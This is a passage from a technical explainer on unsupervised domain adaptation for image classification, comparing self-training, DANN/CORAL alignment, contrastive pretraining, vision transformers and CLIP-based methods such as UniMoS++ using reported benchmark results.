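3. Repeat. The boundary moves to about 2.56, and every photograph has the right label.

The classifier can use the second feature to treat photographs differently, so the boundary for synthetic digits can stay at 2. The features have not changed, and a domain classifier could still separate the domains perfectly.

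The result depends on where the boundary starts, though. If it starts at 1, the confident "8s" include real 3s with values from 1.75 to 2.5. The halfway point is then 1 again, so the boundary never moves, and 60% of the photographed 3s stay misclassified.

### Alignment and self-training on the same networks

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared alignment with ATDOC, a pseudo-label method, using the same backbones for both. For digits they used a small network with DANN's architecture and either 100 or 10 unlabelled target images per class. For photographs, from Waterbirds and CelebA, they used a ResNet-50, following earlier work that started from pretrained weights. The Waterbirds task is to classify birds as land or water species when the background usually indicates which they are. CelebA has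 a similar link between hair colour and gender.

| Method | Digits, 100 per class | Digits, 10 per class | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 61.1% | 61.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| DANN | 74.3% | 62.2% | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| CORAL | 80.6% | 71.2% | 50.9% | 31.7% |
| ATDOC | 89.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 31.8% |

(The digit columns are averages over three source-target pairs.)

In the digit tests, self-training beat DANN by 15 points and CORAL by 8 when there were 100 unlabelled target images per class. With 10 per class, its lead over CORAL shrank to 2 points, and on one pair, SVHN to MNIST, it did no better than the source-only model. Kim and colleagues chose every method's settings using 10 labelled target images per class, so a developer in the 10-image test would have as many labelled images as unlabelled ones.

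Both methods did worse than the source-only model on both photograph datasets, DANN by about 12 points. Kim and colleagues blame the misleading backgrounds and other attributes, but the class proportions in the test are another difficulty. The source contains three of the four combinations of label and attribute, and the target contains only the fourth, so every target image has the same label. Perfect alignment then forces errors, as it does whenever class proportions differ greatly between domains.

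Kim and colleagues' own method trains ten classifiers on random samples of the source, uses mixtures of their predictions as soft target labels, and trains the final classifier against the mixtures on which it does worst. It does not match the domains. It reached 87.3% on Waterbirds and 85.0% on CelebA, or 83.3% and 76.0% when they chose its settings without target labels.

### Why contrastive pretraining can transfer

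Pretraining on unlabelled images from both domains is another alternative to alignment. SwAV, one such method, did well on the tumour slides in WILDS 2.0. Contrastive pretraining, a related approach, trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. *Connect, Not Collapse*, a 2022 paper by Shen, Jones and colleagues, found that contrastive pretraining on both domains, followed by fine-tuning on source labels, was competitive with strong adaptation methods, even though the features still differed substantially between domains.

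Their explanation depends on how easily random crops and colour changes can make images from different groups look alike. Take synthetic and photographed 3s and 8s. An altered synthetic 3 might resemble a photographed 3, which shows the same digit, or a synthetic 8, which has the same style. It should resemble a photographed 8 less often, because both digit and style differ. Pretraining puts groups that are easily confused closer together, so the four groups end up roughly at the corners of a rectangle:

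| Group | First feature (digit) | Second feature (style) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Photographed 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Photographed 8 | 1 | 1 |

The second feature is constant in the source, so it doesn't help a classifier predict the labels. A classifier that learns to split the synthetic digits at 0.5 on the first feature also labels every photograph correctly, even though the second feature identifies the domain perfectly. DANN would train the network to remove the second feature, and could match photographed 3s with synthetic 8s in the process.

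This explanation also depends on altered synthetic digits resembling photographs of the same digit more often than photographs of other digits, which can't be checked without target labels. If altered synthetic 3s more often resembled photographed 8s, pretraining could group the wrong digits together, and the source classifier would get the photographs wrong.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

Newer image methods score much higher than DANN, but often because they start from a stronger backbone. When Chaddad and colleagues reran both methods on Office, SSRT, which refines a vision transformer using perturbed target images, scored 91.6%, compared with 85.0% for DANN on a ResNet-50. The difference could come from the adaptation method or from the transformer. SSRT was also sensitive to its training setup. On Office-Home it scored 72.4% with small batches, far below the 85.4% that Chaddad and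 colleagues list from earlier work, though still above DANN's 63.1%.

*Unified Modality Separation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists results with and without adaptation for the same backbone on the full DomainNet dataset, which has 345 classes in six styles. SSRT raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 38.1% to 45.2%, and CDTrans raised a similar transformer's from 36.7% to 45.2%. Adaptation still adds seven to nine points on these networks. The comparison has no results for DANN or Deep CORAL, so it doesn't show whether simple alignment would have done as well.

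The largest gains come from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar features. CLIP can classify an image without any source labels by comparing its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a chair". It scores 84.4% on VisDA-2017 this way, compared with 73.8% for DANN with Acuna and colleagues' improved training. Li and colleagues' adapted version of CLIP scores 88.1% on VisDA-2017 and 63.8% on DomainNet.

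CLIP does much worse on images unlike those in its training data. Without further training, it scores 50.1% on Camelyon17's tumour slides, no better than guessing. Li and colleagues' version scored 89.5% after training on labelled slides from the source hospitals and no images from the target hospital. On DomainNet's quick drawings, the hardest target, it averaged 25.0%, compared with 27.0% for PMTrans, which fine-tunes a transformer without CLIP's training on captions. Large-scale pretraining can therefore make adaptation almost unnecessary on familiar images but still leave a large gap on specialised ones.

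### Splitting CLIP features into image and language parts

Li and colleagues' method, UniMoS++, adapts the idea behind domain separation networks. It splits CLIP's image features into a part related to language and a part specific to images, using the same two small networks for both domains, whereas domain separation networks split features into shared and domain-specific parts.

The split exists because CLIP's image and text features remain in different regions even after CLIP is trained to match them. A classifier that uses text does better on some images, such as those of a file cabinet, while one that uses only visual features does better on others, such as those of a chair. Aligning everything through text would lose the visual information that helps with images like the chair.

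CLIP itself stays frozen, and training has four main parts:

1. The language part gets its class prediction from its similarity to text descriptions of the classes. On target images, it also learns to imitate CLIP's original predictions.
2. The image part gets its prediction from an ordinary classifier. Its target pseudo-labels come from grouping the images around an average feature for each class.
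3. A discriminator learns to tell image parts from language parts on the source. The splitting networks then learn to produce target parts that the discriminator can tell apart in the same way, which brings each part closer to its source counterpart.
4. A weighted average combines the two predictions, with a weight that the method estimates without target labels.

UniMoS++ classifies from both parts, whereas DSN uses the shared part alone. The orthogonality loss in UniMoS++ is modelled on DSN's but is weaker, because it penalises only the squared dot product of the two parts for each image. If the language part is (s, 0) and the image part is (0, s), where s varies between images, the dot product is always zero even though both parts contain the same information. DSN's loss would penalise this duplication because it compares every feature in one part with every feature in the other.

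On Office-Home, UniMoS++ raised CLIP's accuracy from 71.8% to 78.0% with a ResNet-50 and from 82.4% to 86.8% with a vision transformer. Most of the improvement probably doesn't depend on splitting the features. In a version that also used labels for 5% of the target images, the full method reached 82.4% with the ResNet-50, compared with 81.2% for adapting an image classifier and a text classifier separately and then combining their predictions. Splitting the features and training the parts together therefore added only 1.2 points.
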